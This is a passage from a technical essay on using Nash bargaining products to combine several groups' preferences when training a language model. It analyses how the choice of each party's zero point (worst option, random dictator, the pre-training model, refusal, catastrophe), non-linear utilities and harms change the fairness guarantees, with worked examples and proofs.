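| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | **52** | 49 |
| 10 | **220** | 196 |

Adding a constant $c$ to both parties' utilities makes the products $10+11c+c^2$ and $16+8c+c^2$. The first is larger when $c>2$, so the choice switches above that value. If the model may randomise between the two outcomes, the change is gradual. The probability of the first outcome that maximises the product is $(4+c)/12$, which rises from $1/3$ at $c=0$ to 1 at $c=8$.

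Even the smallest constant that keeps everything positive may not be a neutral choice, because the limit in Zhong and colleagues' method covers every reward function the model could in principle learn, and the rewards it actually learns may vary much less. If the limit is 1 and the learned rewards run only from −0.1 to 0.1, a constant of just over 1 puts every utility between about 0.9 and 1.1. Switching policies can then change a party's utility by only a small percentage, and the product responds to percentage changes.

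As the constant grows, the product turns into the sum rule. Let $v_m$ be party $m$'s utility before a constant $C$ is added, and expand the logarithm:

$$\sum_{m=1}^M\log(C+v_m)=M\log C+\frac1C\sum_m v_m-\frac1{2C^2}\sum_m v_m^2+\cdots$$

The term $M\log C$ is the same for every policy. For large $C$, the next term outweighs all later ones, and it ranks policies by total utility.

A bound on the difference follows from the fact that $\log(1+x)$ lies between $x-x^2/2$ and $x$ when $x\ge0$. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 before the constant is added. Let $s$ be the utilities under the policy with the highest total, and $p$ the utilities under the policy with the largest product after adding $C$. Then

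$$\sum_m s_m-\frac{M}{2C}\;\le\; C\sum_m\log\Big(1+\frac{s_m}{C}\Big)\;\le\; C\sum_m\log\Big(1+\frac{p_m}{C}\Big)\;\le\;\sum_m p_m.$$

Maximising the product therefore gives an average utility within $1/(2C)$ of the highest possible. With $C = 10$, the gap is at most 0.05, so a developer who chose the product for its fairness comes close to maximising the average.

When two options have equal totals, the squared terms still favour the more equal one. In the earlier A, B, C example, A and the compromise B have equal totals, and B has the larger product whatever the constant. But if A were worth 1.01 to its supporters instead of 1, A would have the larger product once the constant passed 25.

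### A different constant for each party

The data are also consistent with unequal constants, which can change the result even more. The table reuses policies X, Y and Z, worth (9, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4), from the earlier comparison of the three rules.

| Added | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | **18** | 16 |
| 8 to party 1 | 17 | 42 | **48** |
| 8 to party 2 | **81** | 66 | 48 |

All three rows fit the same comparison data equally well, but the Nash product selects a different policy for each. Adding to a party's utilities puts that party at a disadvantage. Party 1 gets its worst policy when its own utilities are raised, because it then appears well off already, and a given loss is a smaller percentage of what it has.

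This is an instance of a general result. Suppose that positive weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$ *support* an achievable vector of utilities $v^*$, meaning that no achievable $v$ has a higher weighted sum $\sum_m\lambda_mv_m$ than $v^*$. Then some choice of constants gives $v^*$ the largest Nash product.

To prove it, pick a large number $K$ and add $c_m=K/\lambda_m-v^*_m$ to party $m$'s utilities. At $v^*$, party $m$ now has $K/\lambda_m$. At any other achievable $v$, the ratio of its new utility to that amount is

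$$\frac{v_m+c_m}{v^*_m+c_m}=1+\frac{\lambda_m(v_m-v^*_m)}{K}.$$

If $K$ is large enough, all these ratios are positive. Their average over the parties is at most 1, because $\sum_m\lambda_m(v_m-v^*_m)\le0$. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and the Nash product of $v$ is at most that of $v^*$. The two Nash products are equal only if every ratio is 1, in which case $v=v^*$, so $v^*$ is the only winner.

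When policies can randomise freely over a finite number of plans, every Pareto optimal outcome is supported. A developer who may set each party's zero can therefore select any Pareto optimal outcome and describe it as the one with the largest Nash product. The sum rule gives the same freedom to anyone who may set its weights. Supporters of the product value it because it needs no exchange rate between parties, but choosing the zeros freely reintroduces an exchange rate in a less visible form.

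### How a constant empties the guarantee

The guarantee that each of $n$ equally weighted parties gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible utility also depends on where each party's zero lies. Suppose there are two parties, and every outcome is worth between 9 and 10 to both. Half of each party's best is then at most 5, so every outcome satisfies the guarantee, including one that gives a party its worst possible result.

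When there are more parties, adding a smaller constant to their utilities is enough to stop the guarantee from ruling out any outcome. Suppose utilities run from 0 to $B$ before a constant $C$ is added, so a party gets $C$ from its worst outcome and $C+B$ from its best. With $n$ parties, the guarantee rules out nothing once $C\ge B/(n-1)$. For two parties, the constant must be at least as large as the whole range of utilities, but for 100 parties about 1% of the range is enough.

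The damage shows up in the policy as well as in the guarantee. In the earlier example, groups of 60, 30 and 10 people each value only their own favourite answer, at 1. Adding the same constant to everybody's utilities changes the policy as follows:

| Constant | A (60 people) | B (30 people) | C (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
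| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a constant of 1, the model always gives the majority's answer, as it would under the sum rule. The policy still meets the formal definition of the core, because the group of 30 has a utility of 1 from an answer it considers worthless and would get only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 by leaving with its 30% share of influence.

Cookson and colleagues discuss a guarantee that avoids this. *Individual fair share* subtracts each party's lowest possible utility before applying the $1/n$ test:

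$$v_i(x)-v_i^{\min}\ge\frac1n\left(v_i^{\max}-v_i^{\min}\right).$$

When there are two parties and utilities run from 9 to 10, each party must get at least 9.5. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't affect this condition, because the constant cancels on both sides. Letting a randomly chosen party pick its favourite outcome always meets the condition. However, the condition uses the worst outcome as its zero, which is a choice like any other.

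### The worst available option

Nash's bargaining problem measures each party's gain from a chosen reference point, so the arbitrary constant cancels out. Zhong and colleagues mention a bargaining version of their objective that does the same. Comparison data can supply these gains if annotators have compared responses with the reference point, but the data don't determine which reference point to use. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that designers have to specify it and usually leave it implicit. According to *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), which applies the Nash product to road traffic, the right choice depends on the application and might be the status quo, an outside option, a minimum level of service or a baseline allocation.

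The simplest choice for each party's zero is its worst available option. A developer can find this from the learned rewards alone. With this zero, no party's gain is ever negative, and the $1/n$ guarantee becomes individual fair share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list it among the natural choices for bargaining between moral theories.

The weakness of setting each party's zero at its worst result is that the choice then depends on options nobody would choose. Among X, Y and Z, party 1's worst result is 4 and party 2's is 1. The gains over those results are (5, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), so Y has the largest product. Now add a policy W that is worth −8 to party 1 and 0 to party 2. Both parties rank W last, but it moves the zero to (−8, 0), and the products for X, Y and Z become 17, 42 and 48, so Z wins. Party 1 ends up with less because W is worse for it than for party 2. If the developer deletes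 W from the list, Y wins again.

The rat experiment in the earlier grant-making example moves the zero in the same way. Cash transfers beat disease eradication 600 to 585 when the experiment is on the list, but lose 0 to 45 when it is removed.

This problem is hard to limit for a language model because it can produce an enormous number of responses, including threats, abuse and dangerous instructions. Somebody has to decide which of them count as available, and parties will also differ in how bad they find the worst ones.

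Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each party's lowest utility among Pareto optimal options only. This removes W, and options that everyone rejects no longer affect the zero. But it leaves in any extreme option that a single party likes. Suppose W were worth −8 to party 1 and 4.1 to party 2. It would then be party 2's favourite and so Pareto optimal. The zero would move to (−8, 1), and the products for X, Y and Z would be 0, 28 and 36. Z would win again, and party 2 would gain from having an extreme favourite even though the model never adopts it.

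### A random dictator

Another candidate for each party's zero is its expected utility if one party were drawn at random to decide everything. Options that nobody would pick don't affect this zero, and any policy that leaves every party at or above it satisfies individual fair share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the zero is not well defined if a party has several equally good favourites, because the other parties may care a great deal which one it picks.

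A more serious difficulty is that the draw may leave little to bargain over. If half the population wants A, half wants C and there is no better compromise, the random dictator gives each half its choice with probability 1/2. No policy improves on this for both halves, so the draw itself is the only acceptable result. This is harmless here, because the Nash product gives the same policy when each party's zero is its worst option. The difficulty matters more when money is involved and each party can spend its own share well.

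This problem arose in a tool that uses Nash's rule to divide a charitable budget among moral views. Its developers first set the zero at what each view would get by spending its own share of the budget. Each view often had projects that suited it very well, so all the views did better under this default than under any adjustment, and the tool found no compromises. When the developers switched to a neutral zero, the tool found compromises, but many of the views would have done better spending their own share. The developers concluded that the results were very sensitive to the default and that anyone content with it had disproportionate bargaining power.

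Group size can also count twice, because a larger group gets both more weight in the product and a higher starting point from the random dictator. In the example with groups of 60, 30 and 10 and a compromise D worth 1/2 to everyone, the random dictator gives the groups 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the product measures gains from those values and also weights the groups by size, the model gives D about 67% of the time and A about 33%. The largest group then gets 0.67 and the other two get 0.33 each, compared with 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 when the product measures gains from zero.

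A variant replaces the random party with a random option. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), which studies how to assign people to options, sets each agent's zero at the agent's average utility over all the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly use the utility of a random choice between two responses. Averaging makes the zero depend on how the developer lists the options. For X, Y and Z, the averages are 6.33 for party 1 and 2.67 for party 2. If the list contains Z twice, perhaps in slightly different wording, they become 5.75 and 3, which strengthens party 2's position. A language model can phrase almost any answer in thousands of ways, so the developer would need to prune the list carefully for the average to be meaningful.

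### The model before training

Ordinary RLHF already has a reference point, the model from which training starts. If this model were the zero, every party would have to gain from training. The developer can estimate each party's zero by averaging that party's rewards over responses sampled from the reference model. Work on training one network for several tasks uses a similar zero. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method in which the tasks bargain over each change to the network, and the disagreement point is no change.

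Fairness can be a reason to measure from the status quo. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* suggests that when agents start from very different levels of utility, it may make more sense to compare their relative gains and losses than their final levels.

For a language model, however, the starting point reflects whatever text its makers collected. Suppose the compromise B is worth 0.6 to each half of the population, and the reference model answers A 80% of the time and C 20%. The zero is then (0.8, 0.2). Always answering B would give A's supporters less than 0.8, so the rule excludes it. The largest product comes from answering A about 58% of the time and B about 42%, which gives A's supporters 0.83 and C's supporters 0.25. If the zero were (0, 0), the model would always answer B and each half would get 0.6. A bias in the training text therefore entitles A's supporters to at least 0.8, at the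 expense of C's supporters.

The opposite problem arises if the reference model is very bad. A raw pretrained model may ignore questions altogether, and then any competent policy is a huge improvement for everyone. The low zero in effect adds a constant to each party's gain that is large compared with the differences between competent policies, so the product behaves like the sum rule. A developer could avoid this by using the current model as the reference, but that would preserve whatever advantages the last round of training gave to particular parties.

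### Refusing to answer

A model can decline almost any request, so refusal is a plausible meaning for "no agreement". Using refusal also makes the zero measurable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) starts from the problem that an ordinary reward model can find the best of several sampled responses without showing whether it is acceptable. The paper proposes adding an outside option to the choice data, which is to reject the response. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over rejection, which removes the arbitrary constant. If they choose it 88% of the time, its reward is about 2. At 50% it is 0, and at 27% it is about −1.

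The same method could use refusal as the outside option that sets each party's own zero, but parties disagree about refusal too. Suppose one party thinks the model should never help with hunting. That party likes refusal best on a question about hunting, so any answer puts it below zero. If every party must stay at or above zero on every prompt, anyone who wants the model to refuse has a veto.

Measuring each party's utility over all prompts removes the veto, because a party can lose on hunting and gain elsewhere. The zero is then a model that refuses everything. Most of what a useful model does is uncontroversial, so nearly everyone would be far above this zero whatever the model did about hunting. If the uncontroversial answers are worth 20 to each party and the disputed ones between 0 and 1, the utilities run from 20 to 21, and by the bound above the policy is within 0.025 of the highest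 average. The random-dictator zero doesn't have this problem, since any party would have the model give the uncontroversial answers.

Refusal also harms some people more than others. Someone who can pay a lawyer loses little if the model won't answer a legal question, while someone with no other source of advice may lose a lot. The Nash product would treat the first person as the stronger bargainer and give their preferences more weight. This is a reasonable prediction of how the two would bargain, but a poor reason to serve the first person better.

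### A catastrophe

Some proposals for very powerful AI systems set the zero at a disaster. In one, discussed on an alignment forum, everyone affected by the system bargains over what it should do, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies. Its proposer argued that this is the natural choice if the alternative to an aligned system is a misaligned one that kills everybody. This zero would guarantee each person an outcome no worse than death.

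This is a very low floor. The proposer acknowledged that under the Nash product, a well-known person whom millions wanted to mistreat might end up only slightly better off than dead. He or she thought Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would protect such people better. Others in the discussion worried about people who would not mind extinction. Someone who believes human life contains more suffering than happiness may rank most futures below extinction, and if every person must gain, a handful of such people could rule out nearly every agreement. Leaving them out requires a rule for which values are too extreme, and that rule might also exclude people with serious concerns about suffering.

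The proposer's later version has two rounds. In the first, people bargain with altered preferences, in which each person assumes that everybody else's experiences are as good as that person could wish. This is meant to stop anyone from using the bargain to harm others. The result becomes the zero for the second round, which uses people's real preferences. Neither version gives people a reason to be honest. A participant in the discussion noted that people could gain by claiming that acceptable outcomes are worse than death, because this would rule those outcomes out. If too many people did so, no outcome would be left for them to agree on.

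Even if everyone is honest and prefers survival, a distant zero gives the least influence to the people who most fear the catastrophe, because a party that stands $D_m$ above it has a weight of about $1/D_m$ in the choice among ordinary policies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a moral theory with a credence of only 1% can determine the choice completely if the zero is far worse according to the other theory.

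The same thing can happen in a population of 100. Suppose that 99 people value A at 1 and B at 0, and one person values A at 0 and B at 1. The catastrophe is worth −200 to each of the 99 and −1 to the one. Switching from A to B lowers each of the 99 people's gains over the catastrophe from 201 to 200 and raises the other person's from 1 to 2. The 99 losses together multiply the product by about 0.61 and the one gain doubles it, so the product rises by about 22%. The model therefore selects B, which only one person in 100 prefers, and no lottery between A and B gives a higher product.

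## Utilities that do not grow in proportion to what is received

In a market where all parties have equal budgets, each gets the best bundle it can afford. Maximizing the Nash product gives the same division if doubling a party's bundle doubles its utility. But a second helping is usually worth less than the first, and maximizing the product can then give a party less than its budget would buy.

The equivalence requires utility to be *homogeneous of degree one*, which means that $u(tx)=t\,u(x)$ for every positive $t$. Such utilities need not be linear. Xu and colleagues list examples such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$, for a buyer who needs two goods in equal amounts, and $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$. In 1961 Eisenberg extended his result with Gale to all such utilities that are also concave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their utilities. Utilities with diminishing returns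 are usually concave too, but they don't grow in proportion to the bundle.

### Parties that don't spend their whole budget

Differentiating $u(tx)=t\,u(x)$ with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives Euler's identity:

$$\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_j}=u(x).$$

This determines how much each party spends. As in the linear case, a good $j$ that party $i$ receives has the price $p_j=\frac{B_i}{u_i}\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}}$. Multiplying by $x_{ij}$ and adding up over goods gives the party's spending:

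$$\sum_j p_jx_{ij}=e_iB_i,\qquad e_i=\frac{1}{u_i}\sum_j x_{ij}\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

The number $e_i$ is roughly the percentage by which the party's utility would rise if it got 1% more of everything. Under homogeneity of degree one, Euler's identity makes $e_i$ equal 1, so the party spends exactly its budget. For other concave utilities that are zero when the party gets nothing, $e_i$ is at most 1, because a concave function never rises above its tangent, and comparing the two at the zero bundle gives $0\le u_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\,\partial u_i/\partial x_{ij}$. A party whose utility flattens has $e_i$ below 1 and therefore has money left over. It could buy something better at the same prices, so the division is not a market equilibrium.

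Suppose one good is to be divided between two parties with budgets of 1, and the first party's utility equals its share. In a market, both would spend everything on the only good available, so each would get half whatever the shape of the second party's utility. The product's answer depends on that shape:

| Second party's utility from a share $z$ | Share under the product | Part of budget spent | Share in the market |
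|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| $\sqrt z$ | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| $z/(z+0.1)$ | 23.2% | 30% | 50% |

For the square root, the rule maximises $\log(1-z)+\frac12\log z$. Setting the slope to zero gives $\frac1{1-z}=\frac1{2z}$, so $z=1/3$. Because of the factor of one half, the rule treats this party like one with a linear utility and half the weight. If the first party's utility were also a square root, both parties' weights would be halved and each would get half the good. The problem arises when returns diminish faster for some parties than for others.

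In the last row, the second party is nearly satisfied with a small share. The slope condition is $\frac{0.1}{z(z+0.1)}=\frac1{1-z}$, or $z^2+0.2z-0.1=0$, which gives $z\approx0.232$.

This division is not obviously unfair, because each party gets about 77% of the utility it would have from the whole good. For the second party, that is about 0.70 out of a possible 0.91. If $a$ and $b$ are the two parties' utilities as fractions of their best, the efficient divisions satisfy $1.1(a+b-1)=ab$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change this equation, so Nash's symmetry condition requires $a=b$. The market division would give the first party 50% of its best utility and the second 92%. So the bargaining argument supports giving the second party 23% of the good here and the market argument supports giving it half, although the two agree when both utilities are linear.

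The market's supporters can reply that both parties want as much as possible, and that being easy to please is a strange reason to get less. A party would also do well to hide that it is easy to please, since the second party would get half if it claimed that its utility was linear.

### What survives diminishing returns

Proportional fairness still holds whenever utilities are concave and any mixture of two available outcomes is also available. The earlier proof needs only one change. By concavity, a small step $\varepsilon$ from the Nash outcome $x$ towards an alternative $y$ now gives party $i$ at least $u_i(x)+\varepsilon\,(u_i(y)-u_i(x))$, rather than exactly this amount. So the ratios $u_i(y)/u_i(x)$ still average at most 1, and each party still gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible utility.

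Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, apply the same reasoning to organisations that train one shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation's utility is a constant minus the model's expected error on its data, so the result depends on the constant, as it did for rewards. The fairness test is the core as defined earlier, in which a group $S$ that leaves keeps only $|S|/n$ of the utility from the model it chooses. When the error is a convex function of the model's parameters, the model with the largest product passes this test. The error of a neural network is not convex, and for neural networks Chaudhury and colleagues prove only an approximate version of this result that holds near the trained model.

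Kroer and Peters call this a much weaker notion of the core than their own, which gives a group $|S|/n$ of the resources instead. With diminishing returns, half the resources provide more than half the utility, so the test based on resources is harder to pass. The square-root division fails it:

| Guarantee | With concave utilities | Second party in the square-root division |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative raises utilities by a positive percentage on average | Always holds | Taking the whole good raises its utility by 73%, but the first party loses 100% |
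| At least $1/n$ of one's best utility | Always holds | Gets 0.58, and half its best is 0.5 |
| Core, counting shares of utility | Always holds | Can't gain by leaving with half its best utility |
| Market equilibrium | Can fail | Spends half its budget |
| No envy when budgets are equal | Can fail | Has a third and would prefer the other party's two-thirds |
| At least as good as an equal split | Can fail | An equal split would give it 0.71 |
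| Core, counting shares of resources | Can fail | Would leave with half the good |

### How far the product can stray from the market

*Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) shows that these failures are limited when parties divide goods. It assumes that each party's utility is concave, never falls when the party receives more, and is zero when it receives nothing.

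At the prices implied by the product, every party gets at least half the utility of the best bundle it could afford. To see why, let $y$ be any bundle that costs party $i$ at most $B_i$. A concave function lies below its tangent, and no good's slope exceeds $p_ju_i/B_i$, with equality for the goods the party has. So

$$u_i(y)\le u_i(x)+\sum_j\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}}(y_j-x_{ij})\le u_i(x)\left(1+\frac{p\cdot y-p\cdot x_i}{B_i}\right)\le(2-e_i)\,u_i(x).$$

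If a party spends its whole budget, $e_i=1$ and it has the best bundle it can afford. If it spends almost nothing, it may get only slightly more than half the utility of that best bundle. The same bound limits envy when budgets are equal. Nobody spends more than their budget, so each party can afford everyone else's bundle and values none of them at more than twice its own. Garg and colleagues call this half envy-freeness.

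The factor of two can't be improved. In a simplified version of their example, one party's utility is its share of a single good, while the other values the first tenth at 1 and each further tenth at 0.1. Maximizing the product gives the second party exactly a tenth of the good, which uses 11% of its budget. Its whole budget would buy 90% of the good, which it values at 1.8, compared with 1 for the tenth it receives.

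That comparison uses the product's own prices. Prices in an actual market might be different, and there may be several equilibria that suit different parties. Garg and colleagues therefore also compare each party's utility with the most it could get in *any* equilibrium. They prove that the product gives every party at least half of this for a broad class of utilities, which includes all those that add up a separate concave function for each good. The main requirement is that when the price of one good falls, a party doesn't want more of the others. (Demand here means the bundle that maximises $B_i\log u_i$ minus spending.)

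An example with ten parties and ten goods comes close to the limit. Nobody can use more than one unit of any good. The first party likes all ten goods equally, and the others like all except the first good. The product gives everyone a utility of 1. In one market equilibrium, the first good is free because only the first party wants it. That party takes it, spends its entire budget on the other goods and gets a utility of 1.9, while everyone else gets 0.9. The product seems fairer here, even though the first party could complain that it gets little more than half its market utility.

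The guarantee fails when goods complement each other. Garg and colleagues construct a market in which many buyers need a second good only once they have enough of a first. In equilibrium they can't afford that much of the first good, so the second is free and another party takes all of it. Maximizing the Nash product gives these buyers more of the first good, so they then need the second. With 100 units of the second good, the other party's utility is 101 in the market and at most about 12 under the product.

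They also describe a failure without complements. A rich buyer is satisfied once it has enough goods of any kind, but it buys expensive ones when cheaper ones would satisfy it equally well. This failure is less worrying because the half guarantee holds again for that kind of utility if buyers always choose the cheapest of their equally good bundles.

A party can also do much better under the Nash product than in the market. Suppose ten people each want half a unit of a different good and care only slightly about a further good, Z. An eleventh person wants only Z, and a twelfth wants the ten goods other than Z. In the only market equilibrium, the first ten people buy the goods they most want at a low price and spend the rest of their money on Z, so the eleventh person gets a tenth of it. The Nash product gives the eleventh person all of Z. Leaving money unspent is therefore not always a defect,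 because a party that must spend its whole budget may take things that matter far more to someone else.

Garg and colleagues also prove that every market equilibrium achieves at least 69% of the highest possible budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities. Let the budgets $B_i$ add up to 1, and let $c_i$ be the cost, at market prices, of the bundle party $i$ receives when the product is maximized. In the market, the party could buy a fraction $B_i/c_i$ of that bundle, which by concavity would give it at least the same fraction of the bundle's utility. So the party's utility when the product is maximized is at most $\max(1,c_i/B_i)$ times its market utility.

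Let $B$ be the combined budget of the parties for which $c_i>B_i$. Their costs $c_i$ add up to at most 1, because all the goods together cost no more than everyone's combined budget. Since the logarithm is concave, the sum of $B_i\log(c_i/B_i)$ over these parties is at most $B\log(1/B)$. This is never more than $1/e$, so the market's geometric mean is at least $e^{-1/e}\approx0.69$ of the maximum.

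A practical reason to accept these approximations is that a computer can efficiently find the division with the largest product for any concave utilities. No efficient method is known for finding a market equilibrium, even when each good's value rises in a straight line up to a cap.

### When this matters for a language model

A policy assigns probabilities to responses, and each party's expected utility is linear in those probabilities. The Nash product therefore still gives a Lindahl equilibrium even if returns diminish within a single response. If a reader values a 1,000-word answer only slightly more than a 500-word one, the two answers' utilities reflect this, and a lottery between them is worth the weighted average of those utilities. Problems arise when a party cares about something other than the average value of single responses.

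**Many responses taken together.** A model gives millions of responses, and a party may care how often something appears in them. People from a small country might be very pleased if some of the model's stories were set there, but care less about each additional one. Suppose their utility is $z/(z+0.1)$ when a fraction $z$ of the stories are set in their country, and another party with equal weight has a utility equal to the fraction set elsewhere. Maximizing the Nash product then puts 23% of the stories in the small country. A developer who assumed that people from the small country valued every story equally would choose 50%.

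A developer could make the utilities linear again by treating each complete policy as one alternative and considering lotteries over policies. The result stays the same, because with concave utilities a lottery between two policies is never better than the corresponding mixture of stories, but the meaning of a fair share changes. A group with half the influence is entitled to a 50% chance of controlling every story, which is worth 0.45 to the people from the small country. Control of half the stories would be worth 0.83 to them. They get 0.70, so the Nash product meets the first standard but not the second. The second seems closer to what people mean by proportional influence, since few groups with diminishing returns would prefer an even chance of controlling everything to certain control of half.

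**Dislike of variation.** Some parties want the model to be consistent. Suppose two companies each need a pair of documents in their own house style, and a pair is useless to a company unless both documents are in its style. If the model draws the style separately for each document and uses the first company's style with probability $a$, the companies' utilities are $a^2$ and $(1-a)^2$. The product is largest at $a=1/2$, where each company gets 1/4. Each company's best possible utility is 1, so this is less than the 1/2 it would get under the $1/n$ guarantee.

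The guarantee fails because these utilities are convex, so the proof above doesn't apply. A dislike of inconsistency is therefore more damaging than diminishing returns, which leave the guarantee intact. If the model could toss one coin and use the result for both documents, each company would get an expected utility of 1/2, but a policy that samples each response separately can't do this.

**A penalty for leaving the reference model.** RLHF subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

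$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A developer who combines several parties' utilities can subtract the penalty once from the combined score or separately from each party's utility. Existing methods tend to subtract it once. *APPA* (2026) trains one model on feedback from several groups. It replaces the usual reward with a combination of the groups' rewards and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) likewise adds up users' utilities and applies a single penalty.

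Both approaches give the same policy under the sum rule with a fixed total weight, but different policies under the product. Suppose 70% of people want A and 30% want C, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and $\beta=1$.

| Where the penalty enters | Share of A |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 70% |
| Subtracted once from the weighted sum of logarithms | 60% |
| Subtracted from each party's utility | 57% |

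Subtracting the penalty from each party's utility makes the utilities concave, because the divergence is convex. The $1/n$ guarantee and its weighted version therefore still hold as long as the utilities stay positive, but they now apply to utility after the penalty. A's supporters could have at most 0.62, so their 70% guarantee is 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 they already get from the reference model.

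If the developer subtracts the penalty once, utilities stay linear and the guarantee is easier to interpret. The chosen policy has the largest product among all policies that are no further from the reference model than it is, because any policy with a larger product and no larger penalty would have a higher score. These policies form a convex set, so the earlier proof applies within it, and each party gets at least its weight times the best utility it could get from any policy in this set. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result for Nash learning from human feedback, which keeps its bound on distortion when compared only with policies no further from the reference. Subtracting the penalty once seems the better choice, although a tight limit on movement also limits the utility that can be guaranteed to any party.

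### Shared outcomes with non-linear utilities

Not all the results on dividing goods carry over to a policy that everyone shares. Half envy-freeness has no obvious counterpart, because nobody has a separate bundle to envy. Gul and Pesendorfer note that one could describe the same shared outcome using different sets of goods, and that people may envy each other under one description but not another.

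The factor of two does carry over to the core based on shares of resources. Let $x(a)$ be the fraction of responses of type $a$, and assume again that utilities are concave, never fall when the party gets more of something, and are zero for nothing. Suppose a group $S$ could use its share of the responses to produce some $y$ that more than doubles every member's utility. Give each party personal prices

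$$p_i(a)=\frac{w_i}{u_i(x)}\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x(a)}.$$

By the tangent bound, a party's utility can more than double only if $y$ costs it more than $w_i$. If $y$ more than doubled every member's utility, it would therefore cost the group more than its total weight. But at the Nash optimum, the parties' prices for any type of response add up to at most $\sum_iw_ie_i$, which is at most 1. The amounts in $y$ add up to the group's total weight, so $y$ costs the group at most that weight. No group can therefore more than double all its members' utilities by taking control of its share. Kroer and Peters cite the same factor for projects with funding caps.

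Getting into the core exactly requires a different rule. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) point out in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* that this core depends only on which outcomes people prefer. Replacing a party's utility with an increasing function of it therefore leaves the core the same, but it changes the Nash product. If a party's utility is an increasing function of one that is homogeneous of degree one, a developer can undo the function before taking the product. In the story example, this means using $z$ instead of $z/(z+0.1)$, and the small country then gets half the stories. However, the new utilities no longer describe how the party feels about lotteries.

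That remedy isn't always available when a party cares about several types of response and its returns from them diminish at different rates. Fain and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a Lindahl equilibrium for utilities that add up a separate function $f$ for each project, provided that $xf'(x)$ keeps rising with $x$. This condition holds for functions that grow at least about as fast as a logarithm, such as $\sqrt x$, but not for $x/(x+0.1)$, where $xf'(x)$ falls once $x$ exceeds 0.1.

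Fain and colleagues used a heuristic for utilities that stop growing altogether and tested it on real votes about city budgets. It found outcomes in the core that also had the highest total utility. Proportionality and the sum rule therefore agreed in these votes, but the voters had only ticked the projects they liked, and people may be much more divided over a model's behaviour.

Kroer and Peters can handle utilities that add up a separate concave function for each project, provided each function is made of straight segments. They divide each project where a segment ends and treat each piece as a project with its own funding cap. Their method for capped projects then finds a Lindahl equilibrium for the pieces. The steeper pieces of a project fill up first, so the pieces can be recombined into the original project, and the result is in the core for the original utilities. It may not be a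 Lindahl equilibrium for those utilities, because a party may face different prices for different pieces of the same project. Whether a similar method works for other non-linear utilities is an open question. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) uses equilibrium prices for utilities with caps to prove that a committee in the core always exists when there are at most eight voters.

Even a Lindahl equilibrium may not settle what is fair when utilities are capped. In an example from Kroer and Peters, two parties contribute 1 each. Both like a shared project that can absorb only 1, and each also has a project of its own. In one equilibrium, the second party pays for the whole shared project and the first funds its own project, so the first gets a utility of 2 and the second gets 1. In another, the roles are reversed, and every division in between is also an equilibrium. Kroer and Peters's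 method and the Nash product both select the equal division, which gives each party 1.5.

To use any of these methods, a developer needs to know how each party's utility changes with the frequency of each type of response. Annotators who choose between two individual responses don't provide this information, so the developer would have to ask them directly, for example whether they would rather see a view in a tenth of the answers or in a third.

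## Outcomes that harm

The guarantees for the Nash product assume that no party's utility is negative. Otherwise, multiplying utilities can favour the wrong policy. If one policy gives two parties −5 each and another gives them −1 each, the products are 25 and 1, so the rule picks the policy that is worse for both. With three parties and the same utilities, the products are −125 and −1, so the rule picks the better policy. The result therefore depends on whether the number of parties is odd or even.

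The rule can also fail when one party's utility is negative and the other's is positive. Suppose party 2 gets −1 whatever the model does, while party 1 gets 5 under one policy and 1 under another. The products are −5 and −1, so the rule selects the second policy, even though the first is better for party 1 and no worse for party 2.

Recording harms as positive costs and minimising their product doesn't help, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, however large the other party's cost. Costs of (0, 100) therefore beat costs of (1, 1). A different formula is unlikely to help either. Weymark and Tsui showed that when utilities can have any sign, dictatorship is the only continuous ranking that respects unanimity and doesn't depend on each party's choice of unit.

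### Dividing chores

Economists first solved the problem for chores, which people can divide among themselves. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) study a market that in effect gives each chore a wage and requires everyone to earn the same total. In equilibrium, people do the chores they dislike least per dollar earned, and all the work gets done. Nobody prefers another person's chores to their own, and everyone is at least as well off as they would be with an equal share of every chore.

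With goods, the equilibrium has the largest Nash product. The counterpart for chores follows from the wages. Let the wages add up to 1, so that each of $n$ people earns $1/n$, and let $c_i(x)$ be person $i$'s cost in equilibrium. That person's cost per dollar is $n\,c_i(x)$, and no chore offers a lower one. In any other division $y$, person $i$'s cost is therefore at least $n\,c_i(x)$ times the wages for the chores that $y$ assigns to $i$. Dividing by $c_i(x)$ and adding up over everyone gives

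$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{c_i(y)}{c_i(x)}\ge 1\quad\text{for every division } y.$$

No other division lowers costs by any percentage on average. This is proportional fairness with the inequality reversed.

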